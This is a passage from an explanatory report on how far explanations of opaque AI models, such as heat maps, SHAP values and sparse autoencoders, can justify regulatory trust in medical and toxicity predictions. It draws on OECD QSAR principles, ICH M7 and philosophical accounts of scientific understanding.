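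Clinicians were misled even when the explanations pointed to the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, reports that one biased model predicted a high probability of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, but clinicians did not recover from the error. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the prediction but doesn't identify the feature the model used there. Because the ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, a doctor could easily mistake a highlighted patch of bone for diseased lung.

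The survey used written cases, and clinicians treating real patients might take more care. It also tested only one kind of explanation. Still, it closely matches the situation in which a regulator would want an explanation to work, where a plausible model has a systematic fault and a qualified reader has not been told about it.

Other studies also find that saliency maps add little to a good prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

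In one of these eight studies, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as understandable and trustworthy. In another, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and reported greater understanding and trust. Such ratings do not show whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones, which clinicians could not reliably do in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

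Some results are more favourable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but it tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Anything that persuaded people to follow the advice would have improved their accuracy, so the study cannot detect over-reliance. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* provides better evidence of a benefit. When members of the public and the AI had both misjudged a radiology report, an explanation of the AI's prediction moved people towards the right answer. This suggests that an explanation can prompt people to reconsider, but the participants were not professionals.

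None of the experiments described here tested regulatory assessors, whose task differs from a doctor's. An assessor decides whether to accept a model for a stated use, and can compare hundreds of explanations, ask for further tests and consult a statistician. This might make a systematic fault easier to notice. But the company usually chooses the explanation method and may choose the examples.

An experiment could plant faults in some models and give assessors application files that differ only in their explanations. It could also include false explanations, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did in ten cases by shuffling the features and their contributions without telling the clinicians. If assessors found a model as convincing with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the real ones would be reassuring them without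 helping them understand the model.

### What an explanation in a submission can establish

A SHAP table or heat map can support some claims about a model but not others. The accompanying table lists claims a company might make and the evidence a reviewer would need for each.

| Claim | What the explanation contributes | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| This feature affected this output | Direct but fallible evidence, if the company states the method and reference | Changing the feature and running the model again |
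| The model ignores the scanner label | Weak evidence, even if no map highlights the label | Adding, removing or swapping the label in many images |
| The model uses no shortcuts | Very little | Data from new sites, results for subgroups, and a search for likely confounders |
| This prediction is correct | Almost nothing, since a wrong output can have a plausible explanation | Comparison with a known answer |
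| This chemical group causes the toxicity | A hypothesis | Laboratory experiments and knowledge of the mechanism |

Better explanation methods would not turn an attribution into proof of a cause. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this limit remains even when the model is perfectly accurate and the explanation is perfectly faithful. For example, a network could predict every toxic compound correctly from a structure that merely accompanies the harmful one, and a faithful explanation would identify the accompanying structure.

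A reviewer can still learn a lot from an explanation if the company also reports how it chose the method and the cases, and whether the attributions predict how changing the input affects the output. People can manipulate explanations, so it helps if the agency can repeat these tests on the locked model. For the network that checks the fill level of Drug B, photographing the same vials under a different lamp would be a better test of whether it relies on reflections than any heat map.

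## Why do chemical safety rules ask for a mechanism?

Chemical regulators have had written criteria for predictive models since 2004, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on them. The criteria apply to quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), models that predict a chemical's effect from its structure. According to the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a QSAR for regulatory use should come with:

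1. a defined endpoint, meaning the measurable property that the model predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined applicability domain;
4. evidence of how well the model fits its training data, how stable that fit is and how well it predicts new chemicals;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

A known mechanism gives assessors a reason to expect that a pattern in the tested chemicals will also hold for a new one. A mechanistic interpretation is different from an explanation of a model's output. A SHAP value might show that a nitro group raised a compound's predicted toxicity, but the mechanistic interpretation would be that cells can turn such a group into a reactive product that damages DNA. The FDA's draft on models for medicines has no counterpart to the mechanistic interpretation.

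### Where a neural network has trouble

A network can have a defined endpoint as easily as any other model, because this requirement concerns the experiments that produced the data. The requirement for an unambiguous algorithm is more contentious. It exists so that others can reproduce a prediction, and a locked network with published weights can give the same output for the same molecule every time. For some purposes, the OECD even lets assessors accept an algorithm that the developer has not fully disclosed, if they can run the software themselves. Still, Belfield, Cronin and colleagues (2023) write in *Guidance for good practice in the application of machine learning* that people commonly see machine-learning models as violating this principle, which has made regulators reluctant to accept them.

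The applicability domain is the range of chemicals for which a model makes predictions with a given reliability. Suppose a model's training chemicals have molecular weights between 100 and 500, and none contains phosphorus. A phosphorus compound with a weight of 300 is within the weight range but outside the domain, because the model could not have learned what phosphorus does. If the model is a formula with three named properties, an assessor can check each of them. A network that learns its own features has no such list, and it will still score the phosphorus compound. Developers can instead measure how similar a compound is to the training chemicals, but the OECD warns that general similarity scores may not be enough, since a molecular fragment can be crucial for one kind of toxicity and irrelevant to another.

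Measuring predictivity requires independent test chemicals, as for any other model, but the OECD's expert group found no scientific consensus on how to measure it.

The mechanistic interpretation is the hardest requirement for a deep network to meet. The OECD describes how to supply one for two kinds of models. If a model uses structural alerts, which are molecular fragments that chemists associate with toxicity, its developers can explain how each fragment reacts. If the model is an equation, they can explain how each property in it relates to the effect. A deep network has neither a list of alerts nor a few named terms. The OECD allows its developers to look for an interpretation after training, but they should document whether the mechanism came before or after the modelling.

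### From a valid model to an acceptable prediction

Experience with the 2004 principles showed that a valid model can still make unacceptable predictions. The 2023 framework therefore adds four principles for individual predictions: the input should be correct, the substance should be within the applicability domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should be fit for the regulatory purpose. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) says the framework records its ten years of experience with QSAR results under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law.

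Assessors break each principle into smaller elements and rate the uncertainty of each as low, medium or high. Missing documentation counts as high uncertainty unless there is a good justification. The acceptable level of uncertainty depends on the decision. For example, if a rule applies to substances with a water solubility below 0.10 mg per litre, a very uncertain prediction of 0.09 mg per litre doesn't settle whether the rule applies.

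Agreement between several models can reduce the uncertainty, but only if the models are independent and have different weaknesses. Two networks trained on the same chemicals could easily make the same mistake. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, from 2024, added a reporting format for results that rely on several predictions.

### Following an impurity through ICH M7

Drug regulators use the OECD principles when they assess impurities that might damage DNA under ICH M7, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common technical standards for medicines. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*, a review from December 2025, describes ICH M7 as the first international guideline to formally endorse QSARs as alternatives to a biological test in assessing risks to human health. That test is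 usually the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts mutations. Many impurities occur in amounts too small to isolate for testing.

The current *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (European Medicines Agency, 2023) sorts impurities into five classes.

| Class | What is known | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causes mutations and cancer | Keeps the impurity below a limit specific to the compound |
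| 2 | Causes mutations; effect on cancer unknown | Keeps it below a general limit |
| 3 | Has a structural alert unrelated to the drug's own structure; no test data | Keeps it below the general limit or runs an Ames test |
| 4 | Shares its alert with the drug or a related compound that tested negative | Treats it as non-mutagenic |
| 5 | Has no alert, or has enough data to dismiss the alert | Treats it as non-mutagenic |

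For long-term treatment, the general limit is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. A few especially potent groups of chemicals need lower limits.

The company first searches for existing test results. If it finds none, it runs two QSARs, one that applies rules written by experts and one that is a statistical model, which may use machine learning. If neither finds an alert, the impurity goes into Class 5 without a laboratory test.

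*Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case, Impurity A. The rule-based model predicted that it was not mutagenic. The statistical model placed it outside its applicability domain because it contained a fragment that none of the training chemicals had. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) does not allow a company to assign Class 5 on these two results alone. An expert can compare the impurity with similar chemicals that have Ames results, examine its structure for reactive groups, or run another model of the same type. Impurity A differed from the drug itself only by an added hydroxyl group, which is not reactive, and the drug had tested negative. The reviewers therefore put the impurity in Class 5, a decision that required some knowledge of chemistry but not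 of how the statistical model worked.

The models can also contradict each other. *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* (Walter, Webb and Gillet, 2024) discusses a compound that could cause such a conflict. It has a nitro group on an aromatic ring, a well-known alert for mutations, with a trifluoromethyl group beside it. A rule that flags every aromatic nitro group would classify the compound as mutagenic, but a statistical model trained on similar compounds might not.

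One positive prediction is normally enough to put an impurity in Class 3. The company could then keep it below the limit or run an Ames test, whose result would take precedence over both models' predictions. It could also ask an expert to use the mechanism to argue against the positive prediction. Aromatic nitro compounds cause mutations through a reactive product called a nitrenium ion. The trifluoromethyl group draws electrons away from the ring, which makes this ion less stable. This argument, together with negative Ames results for closely related compounds, could justify dismissing the positive prediction. The compound itself is negative in the Ames test.

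### How reliable is the procedure?

Amberg and colleagues ran the models on 15,886 chemicals from company collections, most of which the models' developers had not used. About 17% were mutagenic in the Ames test. The share was about 60% among chemicals that both models predicted to be positive and about 8%, roughly half the overall rate, among those that both predicted to be negative. Under the guideline, an impurity with two negative predictions needs no further genetic testing at doses up to 1 mg a day, more than 600 times the general limit for a mutagen.

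Some of those 8% may be errors in the Ames test, which doesn't always give the same result twice. Expert review can also catch mistakes. According to *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, the accuracy of predictions after such review compares favourably with the test's reproducibility.

FDA scientists reviewed predictions for 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017. They changed 2.1% of the negative results to positive and 4.2% of the positive results to negative. Of the results the models had left undecided, they judged 61% negative and 11% positive, and left the rest open. The figures don't measure how often these changes were correct. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* points out that the guideline gives no specific strategy for expert judgement. Researchers have since proposed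 some strategies.

### What toxicity networks learn

Walter and colleagues looked for chemical knowledge inside networks that predict Ames test results. They chose this test because chemists already know many causes of mutations and can check the explanations against them. The data covered 7,662 compounds. Each network took a molecule's 2,048-entry fingerprint as input and had a hidden layer of 512 neurons. The network trained on laboratory results classified 81% of the test compounds correctly.

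They also trained a network to reproduce the alerts in Derek Nexus, a commercial program with rules written by experts. This gave them a known answer for every compound. To find out what a neuron had learned, they:

1. selected the training compounds that activated it most strongly;
2. selected the 10% of input patterns to which it gave the highest weights;
3. found combinations of these patterns that occurred together in the compounds, and joined them into larger fragments.

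To explain a prediction, they used integrated gradients to measure each neuron's contribution, then divided that contribution among the atoms in any of the neuron's fragments that appeared in the molecule.

The method extracted 39,164 fragments, which covered 101 of the 102 Derek Nexus alerts in the training data. The network had learned from labels based on those alerts, so this result shows that the method can recover chemical rules a network was taught, but not that a network can discover them from experiments. The fragments were also often larger than the alerts, and with so many fragments, some could have matched by chance.

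The network trained on laboratory results is a better test. Walter and colleagues measured how well its explanations picked out the atoms of a known alert, using only toxic compounds that the network had classified correctly. The median AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for integrated gradients applied directly to the inputs, though each method did better on some compounds.

In the network trained on alerts, the fragments often accounted for less than 20% of the neurons' positive contributions to a prediction, and never for more than 67%. Explanations that accounted for only a small share scored no worse than the others. An explanation can therefore highlight the atoms a chemist expects while leaving out most of what the network computed.

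Sharma and colleagues tested contrastive explanations on more varied kinds of toxicity. Their data came from 12 cell assays (about 8,000 compounds), tests of lethal doses in mice (about 40,000) and clinical trials in which some drugs had failed because of toxicity (about 1,000). The explanations recovered 53% of known toxicophores for the cell assays, 56% for the mouse tests and only 8% for the clinical trials.

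Sharma and colleagues suggest that the low clinical figure is partly due to the reference lists, because chemists have identified toxicophores mainly in laboratory experiments. Another problem with the comparison is that the lists mostly contain fragments that cause mutations or are generally reactive, whereas the cell assays measured effects on hormone-related receptors and stress responses. A network could highlight a fragment known to cause mutations without having learned anything about how chemicals affect those receptors.

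### Why risk assessors distrust AI models

*The role of trust in the use of artificial intelligence* (Wassenaar, Minnema and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 27 risk assessors and modellers at the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment. The assessors considered AI promising but said the underlying data were one of the most important factors in deciding whether to use a model. They wanted to know which chemicals the data covered, how the experiments were done and how the developers had selected the results.

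Interpretability also mattered to the participants, but its meaning shifted during the discussion. Some meant knowing a model's applicability domain and the uncertainty of its predictions. Others wanted the kind of detailed guidance they had for existing tools. They agreed that a model should have at least some relation to the biological process it predicts, but were unsure what would make a model interpretable enough. Much of what they asked for is methodological transparency.

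Familiarity also affected assessors' judgement. They accepted predictions more readily when no other method was available. When an established method existed, they compared the model with it, often without considering that the established method might be less suitable. Wassenaar and colleagues recommend simple models where possible, agreed criteria for adopting them, and software that assessors can try themselves. The workshop recorded opinions from one institute, so it doesn't show whether these measures would improve decisions.

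### Is a mechanism a condition or supporting evidence?

Under the OECD's instructions, a mechanism is supporting evidence in most cases. Assessors may ask for a discussion of the mechanism, but they can accept a model that fails some requirements if there is a valid justification. Mechanistic and metabolic considerations are one of six elements they use to judge the reliability of a single prediction. Another is the model's accuracy for similar substances.

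The rules are stricter when a prediction conflicts with a known mechanism than when the mechanism is poorly understood. Suppose a model predicts that a substance will not cause skin allergies, but chemists know that it binds to proteins, which is how many such allergies begin. The company then has to explain why the prediction should still count. This difference is reasonable because it would be reckless to ignore established chemistry, and rejecting every model of a poorly understood effect would waste useful evidence.

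The questions and answers on ICH M7 restate the OECD principles without the words "if possible". The omission makes sense because chemists understand well how a chemical's structure affects its reactions with DNA. But the text asks only for adequate information to assess mechanistic relevance, such as specific descriptors, and doesn't specify whether a map of highlighted atoms would be enough.

A match between a network's explanations and known toxicophores makes it less likely that the network relies on an irrelevant feature of the data. But it is weak evidence of a mechanism, because a network that had only learned which fragments are common in toxic compounds would match just as well. Also, if a network correctly identified a toxic fragment that was not among the known toxicophores, this kind of test would make its explanation look wrong.

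A compound is a harder test when its alert and the underlying mechanism lead to different predictions, as with the nitro compound with the trifluoromethyl group. Walter and colleagues' network correctly predicted that this compound was not mutagenic, and both explanation methods showed the trifluoromethyl group lowering the score, as the mechanism would suggest. But this is one example, and the network could have learned the pattern from similar compounds. Researchers would need many such cases, preferably with newly made compounds, to tell whether a network had learned more than a list of alerts and exceptions.

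### Replacing animal tests

Mechanisms may become more important as regulators try to replace animal studies. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal testing requirement for monoclonal antibodies and other drugs, with AI models of toxicity among the possible replacements. ICH M7 is a useful precedent but an unusually easy case. Its models predict the result of a test on bacteria, the chemistry is well understood, and a company can often run the test if it doubts the prediction. An animal study can reveal damage to many organs, some of it unexpected. Under REACH, as Belfield and colleagues note, a prediction must provide the same information as the test it replaces, so a model that predicts only one kind of damage could not replace an animal study on its own.

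Sharma and colleagues found that animal data added little to their predictions of which drugs would fail in clinical trials because of toxicity. A network trained on cell assays and clinical data had an AUC of 0.994, and adding mouse data changed it to 0.991. But the clinical test set contained only one or two toxic molecules, so both figures depend almost entirely on how the network ranked them. The mouse data also covered only lethal doses, not the slower organ damage that longer animal studies are meant to detect.

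## Can an opaque model give scientific understanding?

A network can predict which compounds are toxic without anyone learning why they are toxic. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can still gain understanding from such a network, partly because they define "understanding" differently.

Suppose a drug builds up to dangerous levels in some patients. Predicting the problem means identifying those patients in advance. Explaining it means giving the reason, for example that the kidneys remove the drug and these patients' kidneys work poorly. To understand it, a doctor must also be able to use the explanation to work out what a lower dose or dialysis would do.

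### What understanding requires

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), combines several philosophical accounts into one set of conditions. A person understands why something happened if:

1. they have an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information;
2. the explanation is true, or at least fits the main data;
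3. they accept it;
4. they can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances;
5. they have good grounds for accepting it.

Beisbart applies these conditions to networks that forecast the weather. In one project, a group of 32 networks did only slightly worse than a leading European forecasting model, although their developers used almost no knowledge of meteorology. Such a forecast amounts to an argument with two premises: that the input correctly describes the present weather, and that later weather depends on present weather as the network's function specifies. The forecast follows, but the second premise is only the claim that the network is right. In a conventional forecast, the second premise contains the equations of fluid motion, which also apply to many other systems.

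The network might still contain an explanation, since its function could break down into parts that correspond to laws or causes. But scientists usually cannot tell whether it does, so they have no explanation to accept or reason with.

In one exception, researchers trained a network on the observed orbits of the planets, then used symbolic regression to show that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" because the researchers had already built two of Newton's other laws into the network's design, along with a structure that represented forces between pairs of bodies.

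### Sullivan's case for opaque models

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, denies that opacity is the main obstacle to scientific understanding. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simple simulation of segregation. Two types of residents occupy squares on a grid. A resident moves to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. The grid ends up segregated, although everyone would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood.

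The simulation shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It does not show how any real city became segregated, which would require evidence that people's preferences drive their moves. Researchers found a limited kind of evidence for this only many years later, and until then the model had high link uncertainty.

Knowing more about how Schelling's simulation ran would not have helped. He used coins on a board, others have used computers, and nobody needs to follow each coin's path. Sullivan concludes that people can understand a phenomenon through a model while ignorant of many of the model's details. She accepts that they could learn very little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks the developers of a deep network know more, because they know how they trained and tested it and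 can use saliency maps to see roughly what it responds to.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One detects melanoma in photographs of skin. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so link uncertainty is low. She argues that doctors can use the network to understand why a particular mole calls for a biopsy, at least in white patients, who supplied most of the training images.

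The second network, Deep Patient, learned from the hospital records of more than 700,000 people. Its developers tested its predictions of 78 diseases on 76,214 patients and reported 15% higher accuracy than with competing methods. One developer said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The network predicted uncomplicated diabetes less well than expected. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested did not distinguish those who would develop it. If so, the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan sees its correlations as hypotheses that clinical trials or long-term studies could examine.

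The third network predicts from dating-site photographs whether people are gay or straight. With five photographs of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. However, the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, and other evidence counts against the theory. Link uncertainty is very high in this case, and Sullivan finds that the network provides no understanding of what causes sexual orientation.

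### Can anyone check the link without reading the model?

Sullivan's comparison is good evidence that the link matters. But all three networks are about equally opaque, so the comparison cannot show that opacity is harmless.

The analogy with Schelling's model is also weak, because the rule that Schelling's residents follow is known, whatever machine runs it, while nobody can state the rule that a deep network follows. Trying every input would not reveal it, since even black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possibilities. Saliency maps help little, since each one describes the network's behaviour near a single input and some fail basic tests of faithfulness.

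In the melanoma example, dermatologists' evidence connects the look of a mole with cancer, but it supports the network only if the network responds to the mole and not, for example, to a surgeon's ink marks. Sullivan would rightly call reliance on ink a problem with the link, but nobody could find that problem without learning something about what the network responds to. Testing the network on photographs without ink would be enough, so this need not involve reading the weights. Opacity therefore makes a well-supported link harder to establish but does not rule it out.

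Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues instead that scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the dependencies a machine-learning model has found. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". Unlike toy models such as Schelling's, she argues, machine-learning models are grounded in data from the start. She regards them as phenomenological models, which describe how quantities vary together and can be accurate without explaining why, like tide tables compiled from past tides without any account of gravity.

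Jensen's description suits a toxicity network trained on careful laboratory tests. The statistical connection between a chemical group and the toxic effect is probably real, and the open question is whether the group causes the effect. The description suits the COVID-19 X-ray models less well, because much of the pattern they learned came from how researchers had assembled the images, so even the connection with the disease was in doubt.

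Part of the dispute disappears once it is clear which kind of understanding is meant. Philosophers use "objectual understanding" for a grasp of how the parts of a subject are related, which can include correlations that nobody has explained. A network can readily contribute to this kind of understanding, as Deep Patient might by revealing that two conditions often follow one another. Explanatory understanding means knowing why they do, which also requires knowing the mechanism. Deep Patient does not offer even a possible mechanism. It shows that one model can predict many diseases, which is a discovery about prediction.

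If later research supplies the mechanism, the network may no longer add anything to the explanation. Sullivan replies to this worry that Schelling's model remained useful after researchers had tested it. But Schelling's model differs from a deep network under Beisbart's fourth condition, because people can reason with Schelling's rule in their heads, whereas they can only run the network and read the answer.

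### Two cases from astronomy

The best case for understanding through an opaque model comes from cosmology, where scientists already have a good physical theory. Cosmologists estimate quantities such as the density of matter by comparing observations with simulations in which millions of particles attract one another. Each simulation is slow, and a thorough comparison requires far more of them than anyone can run. Researchers therefore train an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts a simulation's output.

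*Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* (Meskhidze, 2021) examines two of these emulators. Developers trained the Cosmic Emulator on only 37 simulations, with different values of five cosmological quantities. On ten test cases, it reproduced the simulated distribution of matter to within 1%. PkANN, which uses a neural network, did better but needed about ten times as many simulations.

Neither emulator contains any physics. Meskhidze argues that this does no harm, because cosmologists know what they are leaving out and can find it in the simulations. They can use an emulator to work out which values of the five quantities would give the universe its particular distribution of matter. But they have to go back to the simulations to learn why matter clumps together at all across a wide range of possible universes.

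Meskhidze thinks worries about black boxes may still be justified where scientists ask a causal question and have no underlying simulation. In medicine, a network trained to imitate a physiological simulation of how the body absorbs a drug would be in the same position as an emulator, but one trained on patient records would not.

In their study of black hole imaging, Doboszewski and Elder also judge an opaque method by the research around it. They would trust one for new observations of a familiar kind if its training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, its users keep track of possible biases, and it has done well where other methods gave reliable answers. For unfamiliar kinds of observations, its results should also agree with those of independent methods.

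But they also describe a case outside machine learning where opacity does limit understanding. Physicists simulate the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, using well-established equations. They compared the simulations with 11 sets of observational constraints, and none satisfied them all. Six versions seemed to succeed at first, but each failed at least one test when the physicists ran it for longer. The fault could lie in the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods. The physicists know that the model does not fully match its target, but they cannot find out why because the simulations are too complex for anyone to trace how each assumption affects the result.

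### From the model to the world

Explanation methods might seem to solve the problem by revealing the pattern that a successful network has found. Oh and Jin represent this hope as a chain:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

Each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. Scientists check the first link by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and the second by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check uses information about the mechanism behind the outcomes, so two models could pass both equally well even if only one works the way the phenomenon does. A more detailed explanation, such as a map of the network's internal circuits, only describes the network better.

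Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions. They also accept that an explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided scientists bring in something from outside the chain, such as established theory, evidence from a similar system whose workings they know, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. The most convincing discoveries from interpreting networks have relied on such experiments.

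### A class of antibiotics

Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for new antibiotics by examining which parts of a molecule a network associates with killing bacteria. According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells. They trained groups of graph networks on the results, then used the networks to predict both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds.

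For the most promising compounds, the researchers then searched for the part of the molecule responsible for the prediction. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* identifies the method as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of choices and concentrates on the promising ones. Here, each choice removes a piece of the molecule. The software runs the network on what remains and looks for a small fragment that still scores high. Compounds that share such a fragment form a candidate class.

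To check the prediction that these classes would contain real antibiotics, Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* came disproportionately from the predicted classes. One class was selective against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and the bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh.

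Laboratory work also suggested how the compounds work. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes "pretty strong evidence" that they destroy the proton motive force, a gradient across the bacterial membrane that the cell needs to produce energy. They do this without substantial damage to human cell membranes. The network had not predicted this mechanism. The researchers used its explanation to choose which compounds to study, but their understanding of the mechanism came from experiments. These results do not show that the compounds are safe or effective in people.

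It is less clear how much the explanation contributed. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this work with halicin, an antibiotic candidate the same laboratory found in 2020 with an unexplained network. The review says that discovery lacked a mechanistic explanation and cites halicin's low structural similarity to known antibiotics, about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. But low similarity shows only that the structure is unusual. The Broad Institute reports that halicin appears to work by a mechanism similar to that of the newer compounds, so scientists could also investigate how a compound works after an opaque prediction. The newer method has the advantage of pointing to a whole class of compounds, which gives chemists more to work with than a single molecule.

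### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players might not have. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and found chess positions that illustrated it.

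"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" tested the prediction that AlphaZero's network contained chess concepts that people did not yet know but could learn. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated such concepts, and all four became better at solving them. This is direct evidence that people can learn from the inside of a network. But the group was tiny, and getting better at selected positions may not lead to winning more games.

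Chess is also an unusually favourable subject for learning from a model, because AlphaZero trained on the game itself, under its exact rules. An idea that reliably wins its practice games is therefore a good idea in chess, but a pattern that predicts outcomes in hospital records may not be medically sound.

### Looking inside with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers have applied a more general form of internal analysis to networks trained on biological sequences. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time. If h is the list of the layer's outputs, the autoencoder computes

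f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here f lists the strength of each feature and ĥ is a reconstruction of h. The number of features is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. Each feature corresponds to a direction of fixed length in the layer's activity. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and both output 2. The autoencoder could represent this with one feature for each neuron, both at a strength of 2, for a penalty of 4λ, or with a single feature that points equally along both, at a strength of about 2.8, for a penalty of about 2.8λ. The single feature gives a smaller penalty, so a pattern that often occurs across several neurons tends to get its own feature.

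To interpret a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In a toxicity network, these might all be molecules with a nitro group on an aromatic ring. The researchers then set the feature to zero and run the rest of the network. If the predicted toxicity falls for these molecules and barely changes for others, the network probably uses the feature to recognize this structure when predicting toxicity.

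In 2025, researchers used sparse autoencoders on Evo 2, a network trained on DNA from many forms of life. Some features were active where coding and non-coding stretches of a gene meet, and others on DNA that viruses had inserted into bacterial genomes. Similar work on ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, found features for binding sites and structural motifs. Researchers tested these features mainly by comparing them with what biologists had already recorded. The matches confirm that the networks represent some real biology, but they add no new biological knowledge. The mismatches are more interesting. When a feature for a known motif is active on a protein whose database entry omits it, the entry may be incomplete, and biologists can check.

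The method has several known limits:

- The reconstruction is imperfect, and the part it loses may affect the output.
- The features depend on choices made by the researchers. With a larger autoencoder, one feature may split into several, and a different random start can produce a partly different set.
- People name the features after looking at the strongest examples, and the name may not fit the weaker ones.
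- The analysis needs access to the network's weights.

Researchers also disagree about how useful internal analysis is. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, report that many studies use small models and simplified tasks. In one benchmark, prompting and further training often changed language models' behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. They propose judging such work by the decisions it makes possible. By that standard, an autoencoder would be valuable in a drug application if it revealed a feature that responds to a scanner mark and the company then tested the network on images without the mark, but much less valuable if it only produced a list of plausible feature names.

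### When a regulator needs understanding

People often need only a prediction when they can check it and conditions stay the same. Doboszewski and Elder describe a project in which 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble telescope images. A network trained on the volunteers' work then found 2,487 more possible trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because an expert could check the image. The manufacturer of Drug B is in a similar position because it can measure the contents of any vial.

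Understanding matters more when a decision applies a model beyond the data it was trained on. Doboszewski and Elder describe a cosmology network that learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from the properties of one galaxy, with an error of about 10%. The network failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and its opacity made it hard to find out why. A drug model could fail in the same way if it were trained on data from adults and applied to children, or applied to a higher dose than its data covered.

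Suppose that an enzyme removes a drug from the body and can handle at most 500 mg a day. A standard formula gives the steady concentration in the blood:

C = K × D / (500 − D)

D is the daily dose in milligrams, and K is a constant, here 5 mg per litre. Doses of 50 and 100 mg give concentrations of 0.56 and 1.25 mg per litre, so the concentration is nearly proportional to the dose. A network trained on these doses could learn simple proportionality and predict their concentrations very well. For 400 mg it would then predict about 5 mg per litre, but the actual concentration would be 20 mg per litre, because the enzyme is close to its limit. Further tests at doses up to 100 mg would do little to reveal this error.

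A pharmacologist who knew about the enzyme would expect the problem without knowing anything about the network. The regulator needs to understand the drug here, and an explanation of the network is useful only if it helps with that. A SHAP plot would correctly show that the predicted concentration rises with the dose, but it would not show that the enzyme has a limit.

The same need arises when a decision changes the conditions that produced the data. For example, anyone who wanted to stop sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care had to know why those patients survived. A regulator without this kind of knowledge can ask for data from the new dose, new patients or changed treatment, or restrict the model to the conditions in which the company tested it.

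## Can validation take the place of explanation?

Regulators approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, as long as trials show that the drugs work. If the same standard applied to models, thorough testing could justify relying on a black-box model without explaining how it reaches its outputs. Several philosophers and medical researchers defend a version of this view.

### The case for relying on tests

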